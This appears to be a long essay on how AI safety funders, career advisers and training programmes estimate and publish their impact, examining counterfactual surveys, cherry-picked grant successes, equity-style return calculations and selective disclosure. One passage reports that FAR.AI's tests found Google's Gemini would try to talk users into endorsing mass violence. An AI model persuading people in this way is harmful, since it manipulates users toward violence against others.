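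80,000 Hours counts "criteria-based plan changes". A change qualifies if someone took a different job or graduate course and thinks there was at least a 30 per cent chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the organisation had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria. Staff judged 69 of the cases moderately impressive and 19 the most impressive. These figures come from a comment quoting the survey under the two-year review that 80,000 Hours published in 2023. A fundraiser could have quoted only the 1,021, which is more than 50 times the number of cases judged most impressive. Even the 266 could include many people who would have made the same move anyway, since someone at the 30 per cent threshold probably would have.

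Under the other system, 80,000 Hours closely examines the changes that seem most valuable. It measures them in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). One DIPY is roughly an extra year of work at the height of someone's career, weighted by how much good the evaluators think the work does. The estimates are based on case studies, which often include interviews with the person and others who can assess their work. People may flatter an organisation that helped them, so in at least one year 80,000 Hours had a third party conduct the interviews.

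Brenton Mayer, who ran the impact evaluation until late 2022, described the remaining problems with DIPYs in a comment on the 80,000 Hours review. He wrote that most of them came from staff questioning people directly, which invites flattering answers. The estimates took hundreds of hours and lagged events by years. Raters often disagreed with each other about the same case, and with their own earlier ratings, and the organisation couldn't publish the case studies. Mayer preferred to weigh several sources, including other organisations' surveys.

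A funder uncovered the worst known error in these evaluations by asking its own questions. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* recounts that Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving contacted some of the people behind the most valuable career changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some of them credited 80,000 Hours with a much smaller role than the review had. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on these changes by a factor of two. When 80,000 Hours looked again, five changes that it had scored at 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It concluded that it had been too credulous about how easily it could redirect a career, especially for people who already had ties to the effective altruism community, which helps people change careers in other ways.

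Most of the other errors that 80,000 Hours lists also made its work look better. It gave itself too much credit for speeding up changes that would have happened anyway, because it ignored the skills and contacts people would have gained in the meantime. Its confused treatment of opportunity costs probably made it look more cost-effective, and its case studies often sounded more optimistic than it intended. One error made its work look worse, because its raters became stricter in 2018 about which changes deserved a 10, and this lowered the reported number of such changes by about 20 per cent. The organisation stopped maintaining the page in early 2023.

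Outside critics have concentrated on the weight for impact, which interviews can't settle. A researcher who had helped review 80,000 Hours for potential donors called it probably the largest source of uncertainty in the DIPY. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous would give a move into AI safety a weight near zero. Someone who thinks that such moves often end up helping AI companies build more powerful systems might give it a negative weight. One of the organisation's largest donors in 2014–2018 similarly said that 80,000 Hours had plainly had enormous influence but that influence isn't the same as impact. The donor complained that people had left valuable work on other causes to work on AI.

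In reply, a staff member accepted that anyone who disagrees about the importance of AI safety will also disagree with much of the organisation's strategy. Someone who had built a similar system for an animal advocacy group defended its use inside an organisation, where colleagues largely share the same priorities. This seems right, and it limits what a donor can learn from the figures. Cotra's correction halved the estimate for anyone who accepted the weights, but a donor who rejects them needs the case studies to make a new estimate.

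80,000 Hours has also given donors a reason for doubt. A commenter on its fundraising appeal, from around the end of 2023, quoted 80,000 Hours as guessing that its impact per staff member was still showing diminishing returns, and asked why expanding the team was the best use of money.

### Videos and job placements

80,000 Hours also makes videos for AI in Context, one of the channels in the YouTube ranking. At the end of 2025, it published a retrospective on the channel's first two long videos. The first, about a scenario called AI 2027, cost about $160,000 including staff time and was watched for 1.4 million hours, which works out to $0.11 per hour watched. The second, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost about $174,000, or $0.39 per hour watched.

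To compare this viewing time with its other work, 80,000 Hours valued an hour of viewing at between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but fewer of them would have found the organisation another way. On this valuation, the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of one hour of reading, and the second between $1.17 and $117.

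According to the retrospective, even a value of 1/300 leaves the videos at the cheap end of what 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. Testing a range of values is a better way to handle an unknown weight than choosing one convenient value. But the range leaves out zero, and the team had little data on who was watching or whether viewers changed their behaviour afterwards. When a commenter asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the retrospective's author agreed that the team had no final measure and did not know how much impact it was having.

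To evaluate its job board, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers. According to its update, the survey found about 181 new placements that it attributes to the board. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21 per cent of top candidates. The update also reports that the board was sending more weak candidates than in 2024. Employers know who else applied, which successful applicants usually don't. But a placement through the board shows only where the employer found the person. To learn whether the board made a difference, 80,000 Hours would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

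### What training programmes say about their alumni

Training programmes usually report how many of their alumni now work in the field. MATS, a research fellowship that now pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, is among the more open about its evidence. In a 2026 recruitment notice, MATS says it has "accelerated" more than 500 researchers. It reports that 80 per cent of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10 per cent have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. In an earlier notice, for the summer 2026 programme, MATS counted 446 fellows and gave nearly the same percentages for all alumni, with "about 80%" working in the field. Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, because they have had less time to find work, but it tends to raise the percentage.

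MATS received responses from 123 alumni to a survey in the third quarter of 2025. If it wrote to roughly the 446 fellows it counted a few months later, a little over a quarter replied. According to a working analysis of the survey, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and readers should treat the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

These results call for more caution because the written summary and the table of outcomes differ on two points. In the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, about 95 per cent count as working at an AI safety organisation and about 81 per cent at a frontier AI company, so most must count as both. The summary gives a lower range for AI safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more. It also states that alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but in the table research and technical skill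 comes first, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV with 30 and professional connections with 24. The second difference matters because a programme that mainly strengthens CVs may change who gets a job without adding to what the field can do.

MATS has relied on asking alumni what they would have done without the programme, which neither the 80 per cent nor the survey's outcome table shows. In its 2024 analysis, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. An alumnus who saw a one-in-ten chance of this could honestly choose "possibly", so the 78 per cent is consistent with a large effect or a small one. More specifically, MATS reports that 10 per cent of alumni thought the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14 per cent by one to six months, and 8 per cent thought it had made the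 quality "much higher".

Thomas-Walters calls MATS one of the most transparent of the 17 audited programmes. The survey behind the 78 per cent figure had a 46 per cent response rate, and only one other audited programme had published its response rate. But Thomas-Walters also points to MATS's finding that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and argues that people that keen are the most likely to have entered the field without the programme.

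Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers quickly, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He expects the strongest applicants to take a better option, such as a full-time job, if they have one. Kidd also pointed to the founder of Apollo Research, who said that the safety organisation would not exist without MATS. If that is true, one fellow might account for more of the programme's value than dozens of placements. A survey average would not show this, although the founder's testimony is still one person's guess about what would have happened without MATS.

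Other programmes published less. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, claimed that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no count of the graduates behind the percentage and no explanation of the method. Jamie Bernardi, who had run the AI Safety Fundamentals course there, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the subject already interests them, so the organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

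None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Yet all of them reject most applicants and hold the rejected applicants' scores and contact details. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference in the share working in AI safety would mostly reflect the programme. Public profiles would supply much of the outcome data, which would reduce reliance on alumni who choose to answer surveys.

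Most cohorts are too small on their own for a comparison at the cut-off to give a clear answer, so programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison also measures the effect on borderline applicants, and someone who works with the training programme ML4Good objected that courses exist mainly for their best few participants, who may produce most of the impact. Thomas-Walters answered that those people are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. The two views imply very different values for the same course, and the comparison can't decide between them because it includes no top applicants who were turned away.

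Kidd was sceptical of a stricter test, in which MATS would admit some applicants by lottery, because the mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He considers that a long wait when powerful AI may be only a few years off. The near-miss comparison doesn't interfere with mentors' choices, because it uses admissions decisions that programmes have already made. With older cohorts it also avoids the wait, since the 18 months have already passed. ML4Good, which published its own impact assessment in response to the audit, said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

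## How do funders judge the grants they have already made?

Funders, like the training programmes they pay for, have to guess what would have happened without the money. They hold the original applications and can ask grantees for private details, which helps. But they are also judging their own staff's choices, and if they publicly call a grant a failure, the grantee may be less frank next time. Some funders let grantees see a write-up before publishing it. According to the copy of a grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Altruistic Technology Labs*, the recipient of a $440,525 biosecurity grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reviewed the page before publication. This catches factual errors, but it probably also makes a blunt verdict harder to write.

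A good record also helps a funder bring in money. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the Anthropic and OpenAI share listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The donors who control that money will have to choose among funders, and the most obvious way to compare them is by their past grants.

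Manifund's regranting programme gives individuals a budget to donate as they see fit. In an appeal for the programme's next round, Manifund (2026) seeks $2 million to $5 million and asks donors to contribute 5 per cent to its own operating budget. It argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", and the first success on its list is a grant to a research group called Timaeus.

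### The grant that repaid a programme

In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, then a planned six-month project on how structure develops inside neural networks during training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund (2026) worked out what the regrantors' stake would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up:

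- Timaeus's share of the new money: 20% × $160 million = $32 million
- Return on the money raised in 2023: $32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53
- Value of the regrantors' stake: $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

Manifund's entire regranting budget to date is $5.2 million, so it concluded that this one grant would more than pay the whole programme back.

The 20 per cent share credited to Timaeus is a judgement. Manifund considered it conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team seemed to come from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, though one founder, Geoffrey Irving, might deserve much of the credit. At 50 per cent, the stake would be worth about $19 million. The claim fails if Timaeus's share is below about 14 per cent, and nobody has a way to show that 20 per cent is more accurate than 12.

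The calculation also makes two assumptions about "impact equity", Manifund's term for the imaginary shares that donors receive. It treats all donations in a calendar year as one funding round, and it assumes that each year's donors buy the same fraction of the organisation. A year that raises 53 times as much money therefore implies an organisation worth 53 times as much. But when a start-up sells new shares every year, its early investors own a smaller and smaller fraction, and Manifund left this out. If the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds each sold 20 per cent, the 2023 donors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of their original fraction.

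| Share credited to Timaeus | Return on 2023 money | Stake as Manifund calculates it | Stake after three rounds selling 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8M | $2.0M |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6M | $3.9M |
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1M | $9.8M |

With this dilution, the grant repays the programme only if Timaeus gets at least about 27 per cent of the credit. If Timaeus's share stays at 20 per cent, each later round can sell no more than about 12 per cent.

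The one-round assumption is unfavorable to Manifund. It gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund the same 53-fold return, and so a stake of about $24 million, even though that fund came in later, when Timaeus already had some backing. First investors usually get a better price than later ones. Because the method assigns both funders the same return, the figure can't help a donor choose between them on the basis of Timaeus.

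### What later funding measures

Even a correct share price would not give the grant's counterfactual impact, because an investor owns a fraction of a company whether or not the company needed the money. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that the money let the team start "months earlier." If the larger grant would have come in the autumn anyway, that earlier start was the effect of Manifund's grant. Manifund argues that those months could be very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it fully automates its research. That is a reasonable case for fast grants, but the impact estimate would then need to start from the value of three months of Timaeus's work instead of a share price.

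The $160 million is also a cost. It shows that another funder expected Resolution to do valuable work, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers probably know more about the organisation than most donors do. But funders can be wrong, and the calculated return would still be 53-fold if Resolution achieved nothing. A later funder's judgement also isn't entirely independent of the first funder's, because funders in this field know each other and sometimes share staff. EA Funds, which runs pooled donation funds for the effective altruism community, once announced that the chairs of two of its funds would step down as chairs because they had also joined Open Philanthropy.

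An older grant shows that the money a recipient later raises can be a poor measure of the grant's effect on safety. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as a little-known nonprofit laboratory at the time. This may be the most successful AI safety grant ever made if judged by the money OpenAI went on to raise, but someone who thinks that OpenAI's growth set off a dangerous race would consider it a disaster.

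Other measures are closer to the goal. Founders Pledge justifies its $500,000 grant to a team at the research organisation FAR.AI by citing the organisation's earlier tests of Google's Gemini. The tests showed that Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, and after FAR.AI told Google, the company cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google might have found the problem itself, but the result is at least a change in how an AI system behaves. Some of Manifund's other examples are similar. A $190,000 regrant paid for a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became a standard test for methods that try to remove such knowledge from a model.

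Later funding would matter even more if it determined which early funders were repaid. Manifund would like a market in which its regrantors could have sold their stake at the merger and spent the proceeds on new projects. A commenter on its post suggested a simpler system, in which a large funder that backs a project repays the small funder that backed it first. Lightcone Commons already has a version of this, in which invited grantors can approve a project immediately and are reimbursed from the project's first allocation in the next round. The commenter wanted to stop small funders from holding back when they expect Coefficient Giving to pay. Under repayment, they would have reason to "fund a project especially if you think CG will fund them anyway", and good projects would start sooner. But the small funders who prospered would be those who best predicted Coefficient Giving's decisions,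 so donors could learn little from their records about whether those decisions were right.

### Picking winners

Manifund chose its examples by asking an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to rank Manifund's past regrants in hindsight. It featured the agent's top five and its eighth choice. It published the ranking and linked to a dashboard of every regrant, so readers can look at the rest. The full list matters because the best of many grants will look impressive even if the funder has no skill.

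Suppose a funder makes 100 equally promising grants whose outcomes depend only on luck and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three. About two-thirds of the grants will do between a third and three times as well as the median. The best of the 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and 3 to the power of 2.5 is about 16. So the funder can truthfully present a grant that did about 16 times as well as its median grant, and even the sixth-best will have done nearly six times as well. If the funder makes 100 more such grants the following year, the typical one will do only as well as the first year's median grant.

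The results of this kind of luck are real. If the best grant did 16 times as much good as the median one, donors' money paid for that good whether or not anyone foresaw it, but it would be a mistake to expect the next grants to do as well. Errors in measurement are worse, because a grant may rank first only because the chosen measure overstates its value. Judging grants by the funding their recipients later raise, for example, overstates the success of any organisation that raised money in 2026. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a grantee whose income grew at the same rate would show a sixfold return without having become any better at its work.

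Funders who focus on their successes have a serious defence, usually called hits-based giving. If a few grants produce most of the good, many failures are weak evidence against a funder. If one standard deviation is a factor of three, as above, the best 1 per cent of grants in a very large portfolio would account for about 11 per cent of its value. If it were a factor of ten, they would account for about half. In that case, a donor who penalised every failure would push funders towards safe projects and lose most of the value. Venture capitalists accept many failed companies for the same reason.

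The defence seems right, but it means judging the whole portfolio. The funder should add up the value of all its grants, including the failures, and compare the total with what the same money would have done in a specific alternative, such as another fund. Manifund partly does this when it compares its best grant with the budget for all its regrants and counts nothing for the others, which is a more demanding test than listing highlights. But the only alternative it considers is getting the money back, which is a low bar when funding across the field is rising so fast.

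The regrantors' records could also help separate skill from luck. Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch each contributed to three of Manifund's six featured successes, and Joel Becker to two. That would be good evidence of skill if they made only a few grants each, but if they made most of the programme's grants, their names would turn up often in any case. Anyone with the dashboard could count their other grants and see how those turned out, preferably using a measure chosen in advance.

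### A review of two whole rounds

Nuño Sempere took the opposite approach and began with every grant in a period. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), he looked up what had become of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The fund pooled donations and made mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. The April 2019 round, the larger of the two, paid $875,150 to 21 grantees, after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 led the managers to reopen applications (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). By the time of Sempere's review, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

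| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of what he called a perceived conflict of interest. He also declined to judge grantees who had told him things in private without expecting an evaluation. These precautions were sensible, but they widen the range of possible success rates. Eleven of the other 23 grants did at least as well as expected. Across all 28, the success rate would be 39 per cent if every grant without a verdict failed and 79 per cent if they all succeeded. The grants with very little information also received more money than those in any other category.

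Ozzie Gooen suggested the review as part of an effort to find out whether the effective altruism community should have more evaluations. This created a mild incentive to find a useful result, which would have supported doing more of them. Sempere didn't claim much for the review. He searched the web and two online forums briefly for each grantee, aiming to get most of the value in a fifth of the time. At first he took a lack of search results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

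Sempere published two of his assessments in full as examples. The first covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, allowed for Miles's other income, and judged the grant more successful than expected. He couldn't tell whether the videos had led viewers to become researchers or donors, which he considered the important question. The second covered a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a community centre in Moscow. Matyuhin reported that the money had kept the centre open until 2020, when it became financially independent. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, though the evidence was largely Matyuhin's own account.

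Sempere kept the other assessments private, mainly to spare grantees who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. But he showed them to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful.

The review avoids cherry-picking because it covers failures as well as successes. But it rates each grant against expectations, so a modest project that went to plan counts as much as a brilliant one that did. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent. He found this disappointing at first, then thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Both readings fit the data, because a count of successes doesn't show how much good the best ones did. A fuller review would estimate the value of each outcome and what another funder might have achieved with the same $1 million.

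The fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing, so donors can no longer use the findings to decide whether to give to it. It was closing because its managers had other work they considered more valuable, and because many of the grants they liked best created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million remained, according to Manifund's funder digest. The managers planned to direct up to three-quarters of this themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which waived its usual 5 per cent fee because one of them, Oliver Habryka, runs it. The rest would go to a successor with a new team, the Transformative AI Fund.

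The managers could have handed over the old name as well, but they chose not to. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of them explains that a fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and the new team had not yet earned that reputation. The decision was unusually scrupulous, but it has a drawback for donors. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can, which evaluates funders on donors' behalf, likewise decided that its evaluation of the old fund could not support a recommendation of the new one. Grants take years to show results, and by then the people who chose them may have moved on. Readers of Sempere's review had already pointed out that the fund of 2021 was quite different from the fund of 2018.

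### What Coefficient Giving publishes

Coefficient Giving has far more grants to learn from than either of these funders, but it doesn't seem to have published a review of every AI grant from any period. Its brochure for donors, *Custom grant portfolios*, reports that since 2012 it has formally investigated more than 5,000 grants and helped direct over $4 billion. Those numbers show how much work went into choosing grants, but not how the grants turned out.

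Its leaders have described results in general terms. In a 2024 post that The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, credited the organisation's AI grantees with shaping the policy response to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Berger thought that without them fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act". This is at least a claim about counterfactual impact, unlike a list of grantees' achievements. But it is the opinion of the person responsible for the grants, and it leaves out how much slower policymakers would have been and which grants made the difference.

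An outsider repeating Sempere's exercise would probably start with Coefficient Giving's public grants database. Manifund found that the database omits some of the largest AI grants, including $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. A reviewer who relied on the database alone would therefore miss the grant that Manifund's claim about Timaeus depends on.

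Coefficient Giving has done more about financial conflicts. Its staff must disclose any gift worth more than $50 from a grantee and get approval before accepting payment from any outside body. In October 2026 it extended the principle to its own investments. When it invests in for-profit companies that do safety work, the shares it receives now go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money, keeps a stake. The aim, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), is to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. The donated shares could be worth a lot, since Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

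The policy removes an obvious reason for Coefficient Giving to favour a company it part-owns. It may still have an indirect interest, because it also supports the same charity with its own money, including a $212 million grant announced in August (Coefficient Giving, 2026). If the donated shares eventually pay for nets that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have bought, a higher share price would free some of its budget. Its main donor may have more at stake. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn already depends heavily on the AI industry.

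## Which estimates are published, and what does silence tell a reader?

At Coefficient Giving, an investigator who wants to pursue a grant writes up the case for a group of reviewers, so a written judgement usually exists even when the public sees only the grant's date and amount.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes less about its grants than it used to. Its older post *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* describes a page for each grant, where staff usually set out their hopes and reservations. In 2016 the funder stopped writing in detail about every grant. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked up the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas. These grants averaged $14.2 million, and the main text for 23 of them was one paragraph long. In mid-2025 the funder also stopped producing summary pages.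 The vast majority of grants still get a database entry, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*.

### Why funders and evaluators keep quiet

When Trazzi asked in 2025 whether any public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities existed, two people who knew the funders well explained the shortage differently. Austin Chen of Manifund thought that Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to publish, since they would get their money whether or not they published, and publishing could only expose them to criticism. He also thought that few people have the skill to do this kind of analysis, and that those who do need thick skin to criticise people in such a small field.

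Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, gave reasons that have little to do with incentives. Estimates go out of date quickly, because a line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. GiveWell can rely on slower evidence, such as a 2016 study that Zabel believed had taken eight years from start to publication. She also thought few small and medium-sized donors would act on AI safety estimates.

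Zabel worked for one of the funders whose silence Chen was explaining, and Chen runs a platform that benefits when donors choose projects from public information. Both could be right, but their accounts differ about the unpublished estimates. If estimates stay private because they go out of date quickly and few donors want them, they should be about as favourable as the published ones, but if they stay private because public criticism causes problems, they should be harsher. A funder could test this by letting an outsider compare its private and published estimates, without releasing a verdict on anyone.

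A five-year-old estimate is no use for choosing a grant today, but readers can still use it to check how good the funder's judgement was. If a funder refused to release old estimates even when someone else offered to do the work, the estimates' age could not explain the refusal.

In the same thread, a Longview staff member wrote that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, and offered its advice to people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. So the estimates stay useful long enough to be worth making. That doesn't refute Zabel, because an adviser can correct an outdated figure in a phone call and someone who publishes a report can't. Her point about donors will weaken if many Anthropic employees start giving next year. But funders who want to advise those employees will also have a new incentive to publish, so a rise in publication would fit both accounts. Whether they also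 published unfavourable estimates would be more informative.

The best evidence for Chen's account comes from the largest funder, Open Philanthropy. In its 2016 explanation, it listed the risk that people would misinterpret its thinking, which could damage its reputation and its appeal as an employer and funder. *Challenges of Transparency* says that anything Open Philanthropy publishes can help or hurt its brand, and that writing about results usually means writing about other organisations, which it doesn't want to upset.

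The 2016 explanation also gives reasons other than embarrassment for not publishing. Holden Karnofsky spent more than 70 hours on two posts that only broadly outlined why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropists. Publishing a policy group's plans can also help its opponents anticipate them. Smaller funders also report lacking time. EA Funds thought its old reports explaining each grant were excellent but time-consuming. Linch, who worked there, told Grilo that the Long-Term Future Fund had explained its grants in detail when a round had 27 grants. A later report covered 327 grantees, and Grilo found write-ups of a few paragraphs for only 15.

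One commenter on Grilo's post, who had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought them pretty good, offered to bet that if they were published, someone would find factual errors, others would call the work irresponsible, and another post would cite it as proof that the movement's leaders were incompetent. Another commenter pointed out that GiveWell's spreadsheets attract this kind of nitpicking all the time, and that publishing them had made GiveWell's judgement more credible. Withholding an analysis doesn't reliably protect a funder from criticism. Open Philanthropy's grant for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford bought as a conference venue, caused a heated argument before the funder had published even a summary paragraph.

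GiveWell has an advantage here because it exists to persuade the public. An outside evaluator of AI safety groups would often depend on the people it evaluates or on their funders. In a discussion in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a critic guessed that an organisation could lose a grant for publicly criticising Dustin Moskovitz or his foundation, but accepted that Open Philanthropy's own staff were happy to work with their critics. Even if this guess is wrong, people who believe it have a reason not to publish low estimates.

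### A dispute over scoring criteria

Rejected applicants see little of the reasoning either. Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that shut down in 2025 after its funding ran out. That June he argued that the major AI safety funders apply no formal written criteria to most of their AI governance grants. He had a stake in the argument, because all five funders he criticised had turned his group down. He wanted them to publish point scores based partly on countable results, such as meetings or laws per dollar, which would probably favour advocacy groups over research institutes.

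He sent the funders a draft a week before publication. Several corrected factual errors, but he said none of these affected the main claim. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund has formalised criteria, and that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles. Another had once favoured counting microdooms but later decided that correct cost-effectiveness estimates were too difficult, which left qualitative best guesses. A third grantmaker worried that groups would chase a published target, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff.

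The claim that these funders have no criteria is too strong. Open Philanthropy had published a list of considerations that included an applicant's track record and the cost-effectiveness of the budget. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. But neither published how much each consideration counted, and Green-Lowe's rejection letters contained no scores, so he seems to be right on that narrower point. He was wrong to treat the reply about pointless meetings as minor, though, because the field has no agreed measure of success and applicants can inflate almost anything easy to count.

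Fixing weights in advance would make it harder for a grantmaker who liked an applicant to decide afterwards that the applicant's strengths were the ones that mattered. Funders could get much of this benefit by writing down scores privately, which would also give them a record of the applicants they rejected.

At least one group seeking funding also had unpublished numbers. In March 2024, Green-Lowe sent a prospective donor a 15-page document estimating how many microdooms his group had averted. The donor seemed to find the work promising but gave only to animal charities.

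### How selection inflates the published numbers

Some people who publish their judgements say openly that they are selective. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, draws on three rounds as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and mainly covers organisations he believes are doing good work. That is sensible in a guide for donors, but averaging the verdicts in such guides would give an inflated view of the field.

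A simple model shows by how much. Suppose every project's true cost-effectiveness is exactly at the funding bar, the lowest level a funder will pay for. Evaluators are honest, but their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. Organisations publish the estimates above the bar and keep the rest private.

Half of the estimates come out above the bar. For the upper half of a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.80 standard deviations:

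typical published estimate = 3^0.80 × true value ≈ 2.4 × true value

That is the geometric mean. The median published estimate is about 2.1 times the true value, and the ordinary average is about 3.2 times, because a few very high estimates pull it up. Even so, every published figure is an honest estimate.

Published figures are less exaggerated when estimates are more accurate. With errors of a factor of 1.5, they are typically 1.4 times too high, while with errors of a factor of ten they are 6.3 times too high. Stricter selection increases the exaggeration. With errors of a factor of three, the typical exaggeration rises from 2.4 to 3.9 times if organisations publish only estimates of at least twice the bar.

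In reality some projects are much better than others, so a high estimate is partly a sign of a good project. If the true values are also spread around the bar by a factor of three, the typical published estimate is about 3.5 times the bar and the typical project behind it is worth 1.9 times the bar, so the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.9. In the original model, where every project is identical, a critic who published only the estimates below the bar would understate the projects' value by a factor of 2.4, and supporters' and critics' published figures would differ nearly sixfold.

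Funders also select when they choose grants. A funder that picks the projects it rates highest will, on average, have overrated them, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019) notes that informal comparisons between funding opportunities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation, so a funder can't avoid the curse by comparing projects informally. Errors near the funding bar do happen in practice. Lukeprog, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, wrote that even Open Philanthropy's AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend. If a funder published its estimates for every grant it made, they would still be too high on average, and readers would also need the estimates for the applicants it rejected. This bias arises before anyone knows how a grant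 turned out, so it is separate from the bias created by highlighting the grants that turned out best.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers can't gain by hiding bad news. Suppose five training courses have added 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 researchers. Donors know that each course has measured its result, but they don't know the result. Each course can only publish its true result or stay silent.

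If none of the five courses publishes its result, donors will assume each has the average, which is 8. The courses with 11 and 14 therefore do better by publishing. Donors then know that the other three have 2, 5 and 8, which average 5, so the course with 8 publishes. That leaves 2 and 5, which average 3.5, so the course with 5 publishes too. The course with 2 gains nothing by publishing, and donors can work out its result anyway.

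It would be a mistake to assume the worst about an AI safety organisation that hasn't published an estimate, because most of the conditions that would justify that assumption don't hold.

Readers usually don't know whether an estimate exists. Suppose that only half of all courses have measured their results, and that courses which haven't are average, with a true figure of 8. A course with a low result can now hide among them. If the courses with 2 and 5 stay silent, donors should value a silent course at:

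(0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 6.7

The 0.5 is the chance that a course has no result, and each 0.1 is the chance that it has a particular low result. Organizers whose course has a result of 5 stay silent because donors will then value it at 6.7, while those with a result of 8 still publish. Donors value a silent course less when they think it is more likely to have a result. If they thought that nine courses in ten had measured their results, they would value a silent one at about 4.1, and only organizers with a result of 2 would hide it.

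Estimates also cost money, and an organisation has to pay before it knows the answer. A small group may not produce one because it can't spare a month of staff time, in which case its silence reflects its budget. Publishing a finished estimate also takes effort and is likely to start arguments. If a course minded these as much as losing credit for four researchers, the course with 8 would stay silent too, because donors would value each silent course at 5 and publishing would gain it credit for only three more.

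Funders also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the result. Coefficient Giving leaves a few grants unpublished because publicity could endanger the grantee or make sensitive political work less effective. Sometimes it waits for the grantee to announce the grant first. Open Philanthropy once posted its grantees' applications. A staff member recalled that the meat industry had used the Guardian's application, for a grant to report on factory farming, as evidence that the newspaper was biased.

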